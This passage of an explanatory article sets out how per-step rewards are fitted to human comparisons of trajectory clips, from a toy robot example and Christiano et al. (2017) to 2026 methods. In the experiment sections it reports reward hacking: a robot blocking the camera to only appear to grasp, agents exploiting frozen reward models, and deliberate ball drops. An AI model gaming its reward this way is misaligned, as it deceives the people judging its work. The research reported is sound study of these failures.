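# Learning Step-by-Step Rewards from Human Preferences over Whole Trajectories, and When the Markovian Assumption Fails

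## Trajectories, rewards and judgements of whole behaviour

Reward learning from preferences trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, without anyone writing down its goal in advance. A person, the judge, watches two stretches of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A computer uses many such answers to fit a function that gives each step a number, the reward, and the agent then practises until it collects as much reward as it can. The method belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines that field as one where a human in the loop supplies and refines the objective, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes a reward function beforehand. Developers of large language models use the same family of techniques, but much of the theory was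 developed for robots and games, and a toy robot is enough to explain it.

The agent needs a reward for every step, but the judge gives a verdict on a whole stretch of behaviour. Inferring these rewards from the judge's verdicts requires an assumption about how people judge. An example makes the usual assumption easier to examine.

### A robot, a key and a treasure

Picture four cells in a row. A key lies in cell 1, the robot starts in cell 2, and the treasure is in cell 4. The robot moves one cell left or right at a time, picks up the key whenever it enters cell 1, and finishes the trial by entering cell 4. Every move costs 1 point. Reaching the treasure pays 10 points if the robot holds the key and nothing if it doesn't. (This is a cut-down relative of the Key task in Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance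 Learning*, where an agent on a two-dimensional map must visit one zone for a key before a second zone pays anything. The move costs and the ending at cell 4 are there to keep the arithmetic short.)

The *state* is the description of the current situation that the agent and the reward function use. For now it has two parts, the robot's cell and whether the robot holds the key. An *action* is a move left or right. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a *segment* is a continuous part of one, which a judge often sees as a short video clip. The *policy* is the rule, which may involve chance, that the agent uses to choose its actions. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is the number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *return* is the total reward of a whole trajectory. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the example leaves out.

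The best trajectory goes like this:

| Step | Cell | Holds key | Action | Reward | Value before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | left | −1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | right | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | right | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | yes | right | +9 | 9 |

Its return is 6. A robot that heads straight for the treasure makes two moves, gets no reward for arriving, and has a return of −2. A segment's *partial return* is the sum of its rewards, so the segment made up of steps 2 and 3 of the table has a partial return of −2.

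The last column needs one more definition. The *value* of a state is the return expected from that state onward under a given policy, in this case the best one. (Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that the literature also uses "value" for a moral principle, often without marking the difference. Only the numerical sense matters for the robot.) The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state:

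$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state and $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. At the start, moving left has an advantage of 0, because that is what the best policy does. Moving right has an advantage of −2: one step wasted going out and another coming back. From cell 3 without the key, a further move right ends the trial for good, at an advantage of −6.

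No action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy, because no action beats the best one. Some actions have a positive advantage when the policy is worse. For example, if a robot behaves optimally except in cell 3 with the key, where it moves left or right with equal probability, the value of that state drops from 9 to 7 and moving right has an advantage of +2.

### Why people compare behaviour instead of writing rewards

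The rewards in the example took two sentences to write, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the intention often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

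Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the trouble to four sources. First, the agent may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that detects dirt only through its camera may cover the dirt up. Second, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward. Standard algorithms cannot handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Third, when a task has several aims, someone must decide how much each counts against the others. Fourth, a reward usually has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, which is difficult. Suppose a designer fears that the robot will never find the key by chance and adds 3 points for each entry into cell 1. A round trip between cells 2 and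 1 loses 2 points and now gains 3, so the robot moves back and forth forever and never visits the treasure.

One way around this is for a person to demonstrate the task well and for an algorithm to infer a reward from the demonstration. But the person has to be able to do the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike ours. A person can recognise good behaviour in such a robot without being able to produce it.

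People can judge an agent's behaviour by scoring it, say out of ten, or by comparing one segment of behaviour with another. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. To test how this choice affected learning, they fitted one reward function to comparisons and another to the true total reward of each segment. On simulated robots the comparisons worked much better, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much that predicting totals was hard. On Atari video games, where clipping the rewards removed most of the scale problem, neither form of feedback was consistently better. People's greater consistency is therefore a stronger reason to use comparisons than any general advantage in learning.

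### One verdict, many steps

A judge could compare individual actions instead of whole trajectories, and Wirth and colleagues describe the trade-off. If the judge compares two actions in the same state, the algorithm has little to do beyond picking the preferred action in every state, but the judge must predict each action's long-term consequences. Comparing two finished trajectories is arguably the least demanding task for the judge, who only has to look at how things turned out. The algorithm must then solve the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps were responsible for the good or bad result.

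If the judge prefers the trajectory in the table to the one that goes straight for the treasure, that single answer covers six moves and doesn't show that the first step left was the one that mattered. The answer also fits the theory that longer trajectories are better, or that passing through cell 2 twice is good in itself. Only further comparisons can rule out such theories.

An agent can be trained on verdicts alone, without step rewards, but it learns slowly. Rewards at every step let it learn from one move at a time, because in a world as predictable as the robot's, the value before a move equals the reward for the move plus the value after it (6 = −1 + 7 at the start). Once the robot knows the value of cell 3 with the key, it can work out the value of cell 2 with the key, then cell 1, and it can learn that a move was poor without finishing the trial. A verdict covers the whole sequence,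 so the agent has to complete the trial to get it and then spread it over every move, useful or wasted. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), as tasks grow, each action accounts for an ever smaller share of the outcome, and lucky results become hard to tell from the results of good choices.

Human judgements are also slow and expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues trained agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people judged less than 1% of it. A *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward of a step or the score of a trajectory, scores the rest. If it predicts a reward for each step, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use its output directly.

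### The standard assumption

To turn verdicts on trajectories into rewards for steps, most researchers suppose that a judge carries around something like a hidden score sheet. The score of a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ steps is

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t),$$

and judges tend to choose the trajectory with the higher sum. Writing the score this way, as a sum of per-step rewards, is a *return decomposition*. For segments the same assumption applies to the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found it in nearly all the recent work they reviewed, including the work on language models, and went on to dispute it.

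Christiano and colleagues begin with a strict definition, in which a reward function generates a set of preferences if the judge prefers one segment to another whenever the first segment's rewards add up to more. Real judges make mistakes, so in practice researchers use a *preference model*, an assumption about how rewards determine the probability of each choice. They commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that the judge prefers one trajectory to another is the logistic function of the first's return minus the second's. If one trajectory returns 6 and another, with a false start to the right, returns 4, the model predicts that the judge picks the better one 88% of the time. Researchers then fit $R$ by adjusting it until such predictions match the recorded choices. As Christiano and colleagues note, summing rewards without a discount factor treats the judge as indifferent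 to when things happen within the segment.

Researchers were learning from preferences over trajectories before deep learning was applied to the problem, and not all of them assumed that preferences depend on summed per-step rewards. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) introduced a loop in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before trying again. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) improved how the demonstrations were chosen and needed only about two dozen rankings on two small tasks. They described each trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each kind of situation and scored it with a weighted sum of those fractions, which is equivalent to averaging per-step rewards and ignores the order of events. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference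 Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed a simulated expert pairs of short trajectories from a common starting state. The expert's choices depended on how closely each trajectory resembled the behaviour of a target policy, not on a sum of rewards.

### Two claims in one formula

The formula for $G$ combines two assumptions about the judge. The first is that the judge adds up step rewards, giving each step equal weight. The second is that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that came before. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) list these assumptions separately in *Preference Transformer* and doubt both. Either can fail while the other holds, as the robot example shows.

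Suppose the state records whether the robot holds the key, so that the rewards are Markovian by construction. A judge compares two segments in which the robot holds the key. In one, it walks from cell 1 to cell 3, towards the treasure. In the other, it walks from cell 3 back to cell 1. Each segment contains two moves at −1, so their partial returns are equal and a judge who adds up rewards should be indifferent. Most people would surely prefer the segment in which the robot approaches the treasure. Knox and colleagues make the same point with two segments that both total −2, one made only of optimal actions and the other only of suboptimal ones. The rewards in such a case are sound, but their sum leaves out where the segment leads, which the judge takes into account. The problem is sharpest for segments that stop before the task ends. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for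 RLHF* (2025) notes that judging by summed reward and judging by departure from optimal behaviour lead to the same predictions if two segments share a starting state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

People may also give some moments more weight than others when they add up the rewards in a segment. Kim and colleagues cite psychological work on how sensitive people are to remarkable moments, and an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took longer, and moved their eyes more, when a large reward or penalty was at stake. This is a reason to suspect unequal weights, though the players were deciding what to do next, which is not quite the same as judging a segment afterwards.

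Suppose the recorded state no longer includes the key and gives only the robot's cell, as in Early and colleagues' Key task. Suppose also that the judge watches from the beginning and adds without error. To this judge, moving right from cell 3 is worth 9 points if the robot fetched the key earlier and −1 if it didn't. The reward model receives the same input both times, "cell 3, right", and can return only one number, so the formula fails even though the judge adds perfectly. Whether the robot holds the key has become a *hidden state*, a summary of the past that affects the reward but is missing from the recorded state. A reward that depends on earlier events in this way is *non-Markovian*.

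So whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the designer chose to record. Christiano and colleagues let the reward in their Atari experiments depend on the last four observations instead of one, which is enough to show a ball's direction of travel but not whether a key was picked up a minute ago. Wirth and colleagues had already warned that a judge's true reward might not be Markovian and so might be impossible to reconstruct, but they added that an algorithm needs only some reward function with the same optimal policy. If the key is not recorded, no Markovian reward meets even that requirement, because any reward large enough to justify one trip to cell 1 also justifies a second, and the robot shuttles back and forth as before. A proof that no Markovian reward fits the judgements can start from this repeated trip.

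The two failures are hard to separate in one case. If a step's reward may depend on the entire past, any way of scoring trajectories can be written as a sum, because each step can be credited with the change it makes to the score so far. A judge who remembers only the best moment can then be described as adding up rewards, with one given each time a step beats the previous best. Kim and colleagues would capture such a judge partly through unequal weights on the steps, while Early and colleagues would put the judge's memory into the hidden state, which they allow to describe either the environment or the person watching. The two descriptions may predict choices equally well, but they differ in what a designer would want the agent to learn from them. The robot should learn to fetch the key, but hardly anyone would want it to risk everything for one spectacular moment because its judges forget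 the rest.

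## Fitting per-step rewards to comparisons of short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built the assumption of summed step rewards into a procedure that trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Researchers have since replaced much of the rest of the procedure, but the method for turning comparisons of clips into per-step rewards has barely changed, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

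### The training loop

The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and a person at a screen. Training goes like this:

1. The policy acts in the environment and leaves a record of trajectories.
2. A program cuts short segments out of the latest ones and shows them to the judge in pairs, as video clips.
3. The judge picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The program adjusts the reward model so that its step rewards, summed over each clip, predict the judge's choices.
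5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the new policy's behaviour supplies the next pairs.

These steps run at the same time, so the rewards shift while the policy is learning from them. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, because these had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They also asked many of their questions early. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and after two million frames they were asking questions at half the initial rate. The reward model has to be usable from the start, but some questions can be asked only once the agent is skilled enough to reach the situations they concern.

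### From one choice to a change in every step's reward

Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts at step $t$. The predicted probability that the judge prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with partial returns as the scores. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives its logistic form. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to calculate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

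The reward model starts with arbitrary predictions, and training changes them to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{i\in D}\Big[\mu_i\log \hat P_i + (1-\mu_i)\log(1-\hat P_i)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded comparisons, $\hat P_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and $\mu_i$ holds the answer: 1 if the judge chose the first clip, 0 if the judge chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. For a clear choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the judge picked. It is close to zero if the model was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong.

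For example, if the model currently predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for the three steps of clip A and 0.1, 0.0 and 0.1 for those of clip B, the sums are 0.6 and 0.2. The difference is 0.4, so the model's probability that the judge picks A is $1/(1+e^{-0.4}) = 0.599$. If the judge picks A, the loss is 0.513.

Call the difference between the sums $\Delta$. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\hat P) = -0.401$. Raising any single reward in A raises $\Delta$ by the same amount, and raising any single reward in B lowers it by the same amount. So for each of the three steps

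$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^A_t} = -0.401, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^B_t} = +0.401.$$

Gradient descent moves each number against its slope. If the six rewards are free to move separately and the step size is 0.1, every reward in A goes up by 0.040 and every reward in B goes down by 0.040:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A before | 0.500 | 0.200 | −0.100 | 0.600 |
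| Clip A after | 0.540 | 0.240 | −0.060 | 0.720 |
| Clip B before | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Clip B after | 0.060 | −0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 |

The model would now give A a 65.5% chance.

Every step in a clip gets the same push, whatever happened at that step. The last step of clip A had the lowest predicted reward of the six and may have been a stumble that the judge disliked, but its reward rises as much as that of the clip's best step. The size of the push depends only on how surprising the judge's answer was. If the judge had picked B, the loss would have been 0.913 and the pushes would have been 0.599 in the opposite directions. A tie would have narrowed the gap between the clips slightly, with pushes of 0.099.

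Only other comparisons can single out the stumble. Suppose a judge compares A with a clip that has the same first two steps but a better third one, and prefers that clip. The upward and downward pushes on the shared steps' rewards cancel, so the whole correction falls on the third steps. Real clips almost never overlap so neatly, so the separation is statistical. The reward for a kind of moment gradually falls if it appears more often in rejected clips than in chosen ones. A neural network also spreads each change to similar moments, because all steps share its parameters.

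### Practical choices

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robotics tasks, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, on Atari. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame, as one would expect when one answer covers more steps. In early trials, Christiano and colleagues found that cutting clips below one or two seconds did not noticeably shorten the time per answer, because people need a while to understand what they are looking at. Above that threshold, the time grew with clip length, and they chose lengths close to the threshold. The right length depends on the task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Clips of 50 steps were too short to judge, so the researchers allowed up to 200, but no more, because much longer clips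 tend to make reward learning harder.

A "tie" is evidence that the two clips' reward sums are close, so it enters the loss with half the weight on each clip. A "can't tell" answer gives no information about the sums, so the program discards the pair.

The formula alone doesn't account for judges' mistakes. If the predicted sums differ by 10, the model gives the worse clip a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a judge who hits the wrong key produces a loss of 10 and nearly the largest push possible. People make such mistakes at a fairly steady rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write the adjusted probability as $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. The loss from one answer then cannot exceed 3.0, and the push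 from the wrong key falls from about 1 to less than 0.001. The push from ordinary answers changes much less, dropping from 0.401 to 0.367 in the example with clips A and B. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of human answers. When they gave a simulated judge similar error rates, performance fell little in most games, but the agent did significantly worse on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

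A neural network can memorise a few hundred or a few thousand answers without learning anything general. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by holding 1/e of the data (about 37%) out of training to test each reward model. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on its own random resampling of the answers, and averaged their normalised predictions.

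Normalisation is necessary because adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the difference between two equally long clips unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine a zero point. The program shifts the predictions to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05 and stress that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale.

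The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had all three models predict the answer to each, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most. If the models give clip A chances of 90%, 50% and 10% of being preferred, either answer will count heavily against one of them. If all three give 50%, the answer will probably be close to random and teach them little. In the tests, this method did worse than random selection on some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because its estimates did not improve on random selection and slowed the reward model's training.

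### The judges and their instructions

Most of the judges were contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. They read one or two sentences about the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, averaging 3 to 5 seconds per pair. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

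The judges were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they could see in it. For Atari, they were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so extra lives or a more advanced level would not count. A judge who follows these rules ignores what happened before the clip and where it is heading, which is close to what the formula assumes. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how people judge without such instructions.

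Some instructions specified how to combine moments. For a robot arm that had to reach a dot, they said that being near the dot for a while and far from it for a while was worse than staying at a medium distance. A sum of step penalties gives this ranking if the penalty grows with the square of the distance. For example, distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two distances of 1 give a total of 2. If the distances weren't squared, both totals would be 2.

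### What the experiments found

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. They also blacked out the score in the games and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, because the ending would have given the agent information about the goal. They dropped the robots' penalty for large torques, which a viewer cannot see. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others on answers from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true total. This judge satisfies the summed-reward assumption by construction, so the results from it test only the fitting.

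On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated answers to equally useful. They were clearly better on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn. Each task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

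With 1,400 simulated answers, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fit gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes before a success. Fitting pushes up the reward for every step in the winning clip equally, so if a clip wins because of how it ends, the steps leading up to the ending would gain as well. These rewards misrepresent what the judge cared about at each step, but they may help guide the agent to the goal.

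The Atari results were more mixed. People answered 5,500 queries for each of seven games. With simulated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and improved a great deal on Space Invaders and Breakout without matching it. Human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human answers beat one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

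The method was meant for goals that nobody had written down, and the best-known example is a backflip by the Hopper robot. The researchers supplied the roughly 900 comparisons it took in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and a reward function that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. OpenAI also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges mistook this for success, and the reward model fitted their answers.

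Two further tests show why the procedure uses clips and collects comparisons throughout training. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames and found they would have needed significantly more comparisons for the same results. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model was then trained only on the behaviour of an early agent, and a later agent could score well under it in ways no judge had seen. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

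### How accurate the step rewards were

Ibarz and colleagues examined the fitted rewards more closely, applying the same formula to nine Atari games with up to 6,800 answers, mostly from a simulated judge. They used recordings of an expert player to start the policy off. The recordings mattered most in games where random play never reaches anything worth comparing, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which preferences alone led to no progress. Agents trained on both preferences and recordings beat pure imitation in seven games and outplayed humans in two.

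Predicted rewards matched true rewards better over 1,000 steps than over 25. On Qbert, for instance, the rewards predicted by the model trained on human answers did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over a short stretch, but they gave sensible totals over a long one. The model had learned from the clips roughly how much reward there was, but not exactly when it arrived.

An agent can exploit such errors in timing. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. They saw no lasting exploitation when the judge kept comparing clips during training, because clips showing the agent's new tricks soon came up for comparison and lost. A reward model that worked for one agent may therefore be unsafe to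 reuse for another.

Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. A judge who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. To learn that 100 is much better than 11, the model needs pairs that link them through amounts in between. Sometimes the judges also had a different goal from the game's designers. On Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart.

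### The same formula in 2026

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) still describes fitting summed step rewards with the Bradley–Terry model as a widely used approach. *SP3O* (2026), which uses no reward model, says that most existing work uses the undiscounted sum. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same sum and cross-entropy loss and, like the 2017 system, lets the judge express indifference. Methods have changed mostly in who or what makes the comparisons, how many reward models they use, and which behaviour is compared.

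The judge is now often a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in both images and text. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare images of a simulated robot arm, with 728 comparisons per training run. The arm trained from these comparisons opened a drawer in 89% of trials, about as often as an arm trained on the true reward (86%). But it closed a door in only 39% of trials, compared with 100% for the true reward, and pressed a button in 38%, compared with 88%. Results varied widely between the five runs of each experiment.

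These were single frames, so each sum had one term and no credit had to be divided within a clip. This departs from the 2017 advice, but Katkuri and colleagues had picked tasks in which a still image shows how far the arm has got, adjusted the camera and made the robot transparent. They also asked which image showed more progress towards the goal. Progress is arguably closer to a state's value than to its reward, yet they fitted a reward to the answers. Such judges also can't tell some clips apart, so *SPEAR* (2026) estimates which pairs the vision-language model can probably answer, and asks only about those that are also informative.

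When many people supply the answers, a single reward model has to average over their disagreements. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines four reward models, called experts, with weights that depend on the clip. The combined model still produces a reward for each step, and these rewards go into the same sum. On simulated walking and running tasks with labels from 100 people, it averaged 84.3 points, against 77.4 for the same design with one expert and 60.7 for a plain model that scores each step separately. Most of the gain over the plain model therefore came from letting the reward depend on the rest of the clip, not from adding experts. With labels from only ten people, the extra experts made almost no difference. On a window-closing task where the judges hardly disagreed, the plain model did best.

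Other systems fit a separate reward model to each judge's answers. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) also train a set of policies that strike different compromises between the judges, whom they call teachers, so that people can choose a policy afterwards. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) repeats the standard fit for each user.

Researchers still disagree about how to select pairs. According to Zhou and Biyik, disagreement within an ensemble is still the most common rule based on uncertainty. They prefer to estimate how much information an answer would give about the reward model. For the three predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% above, treated as equally plausible, this comes to 0.35 bits, and for three predictions of 50% it is zero. They represent the uncertainty in a way that takes less computation, which makes this calculation practical for neural networks. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues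 (2026), in *UBP2*, favour pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. Switching this rule off lowered their average success on ten robot-arm tasks from 76.1% to 69.3%, though the labels came from a simulated judge. Adikari and colleagues pick pairs at random and report that an entropy-based rule, which selects pairs whose answers are hard to predict, brought only a modest gain. As in 2017, choosing pairs by a more sophisticated rule seems to help in some systems and not in others.

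The source of the clips has changed as well. Adikari and colleagues first let the agent seek out unfamiliar states without any reward, so that the earliest clips differ enough to be worth comparing. Each time they refit the reward model, they recompute the rewards of all stored experience, which lets the agent learn from old trajectories without using outdated rewards. Other researchers work *offline*, from a fixed collection of trajectories. In the setting of *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people compare some of the recorded segments, the fitted model assigns a reward to every recorded step, and a standard algorithm trains a policy on the result. No judge sees what the new policy does, which was also true of the Pong experiment that went wrong. Unlike the algorithm in that experiment, however, the one that Yuan and colleagues use learns only from actions in the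 recorded data, so the policy is less likely to drift into behaviour that the reward model has never scored.

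## What the comparisons leave open about each step

Fitting pushes up the estimated reward of every step in a chosen clip equally, and only comparisons involving other clips can correct the estimates that shouldn't have risen. Even if we assume for now that judges add up Markovian rewards, unlimited comparisons may leave some facts about the step rewards undetermined, and some of those facts change what the agent should do.

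### Variation between clips

An easier problem comes first, in which the judge reports each clip's total instead of choosing between clips. Suppose clips contain only two kinds of step, with rewards $a$ and $b$. One clip has two $a$-steps and one $b$-step and totals 5, and another has one $a$-step and two $b$-steps and totals 4:

$$2a + b = 5, \qquad a + 2b = 4.$$

Subtracting gives $a - b = 1$, so $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. But if every clip holds one step of each kind and totals 3, then $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ fit, and so do 0 and 3, or 10 and −7. Finding the two values requires clips that mix the steps in different proportions, not more clips like these.

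Not knowing how the reward is split between the two kinds of step is harmless as long as the agent can never take one without the other. If it finds a way to repeat the $a$-step alone, the total reward depends on whether $a$ is 10 or 0.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, turn this into an algorithm for agents that receive one score per trajectory. (They give the example of a self-driving car. A person might score a whole drive but would probably refuse to score every moment of it.) Let each row of a table $D$ count how often each state–action pair occurs in one trajectory, and let $G$ list the trajectories' returns. The least-squares estimate of the step rewards is

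$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse defined. In the first example above, $D^\top D$ has an inverse without any help from $\lambda$. When every clip holds one step of each kind, it has none, and the formula then splits the total almost evenly, at about 1.5 each. That split comes from $\lambda$ and not from the data.

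Efroni and colleagues' error bound is likewise tight for combinations of steps whose counts have varied a lot between past trajectories and loose for the rest. Their algorithm therefore gives a bonus to policies that would produce poorly measured combinations. They prove that the total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of trials (ignoring logarithmic factors), so the average shortfall per trial goes to zero. The proof assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards plus random noise.

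### Redistributing a known return

When an environment gives a reward only at the end of a trial, researchers often spread the final return over the steps so that the agent gets feedback along the way. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this with a neural network that has a memory and predicts the final return after each step of a trajectory. It credits each step with the resulting change in the prediction, then applies a correction at the end so that the credits add up to the true return.

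If the robot that needs a key tosses a coin for its first move and then heads straight for the treasure, it finishes with 6 points after going left and −2 after going right. A perfect predictor can give the final score after that first move, so RUDDER assigns 6 to the move left and 0 to each of the three moves after it. The original rewards for those four moves were −1, −1, −1 and +9. Both lists add up to 6, but RUDDER's gives the credit to the move that decided the outcome.

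Since every trajectory's total stays the same, every policy keeps the same expected return, and the same policies remain optimal. This holds even if the predictions are bad, although learning is then slower. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can evaluate a move from its immediate reward alone. However, a step's credit depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so it is generally not Markovian. RUDDER does not need the additive assumption because crediting each step with the change it makes turns any score into a sum.

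Agents learned faster with RUDDER in 32 of 52 Atari games and faster without it in the other 20. The gains were clearest in games where the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistributing rewards can introduce spurious ones.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, go back to Markovian step rewards and least squares, but with a neural network in place of the table. The obvious loss is the squared difference between the true return and the sum of predicted rewards. Computing it means running the network on every step of a trajectory, which is expensive when there are a thousand of them. Their method draws $K$ of the $T$ steps at random and scales up their sum:

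$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the random set of steps. Ren and colleagues prove that this equals the full least-squares loss plus a penalty on how much the predicted rewards vary within a trajectory. The penalty has its full weight at $K=1$, about 1.5% of that at $K=64$ with 1,000 steps, and none at $K=T$. The new loss is therefore never smaller than the one it replaces, and the gap closes as $K$ grows. Unlike RUDDER's theorem, this says nothing about whether the optimal policies survive if the return isn't really a sum.

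At $K=1$, each kind of step gets the average share of the returns of the clips it appears in. For the two clips that total 5 and 4, this gives $a = 1.56$ and $b = 1.44$. The order is right, but the gap between them is a ninth of the true gap.

In tests on simulated robots with $K=64$, the method usually did better with the smoothing penalty than without it, and it generally beat both RUDDER and the even split. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that the problem has far fewer returns than steps, so many sets of step rewards fit the data and some of them are useless for guiding an agent. The penalty picks a smooth set, which is a sensible preference when nothing else is known, but the data don't determine that choice.

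### When the label is a choice

A choice between two clips gives less information about the step rewards than the clips' total rewards would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers the clip with two $a$-steps to the clip with two $b$-steps depends only on $(2a+b)-(a+2b)=a-b$. If judges pick it 73% of the time, then $a-b=1$, which is true both when $a=2$ and $b=1$ and when $a=-1$ and $b=-2$.

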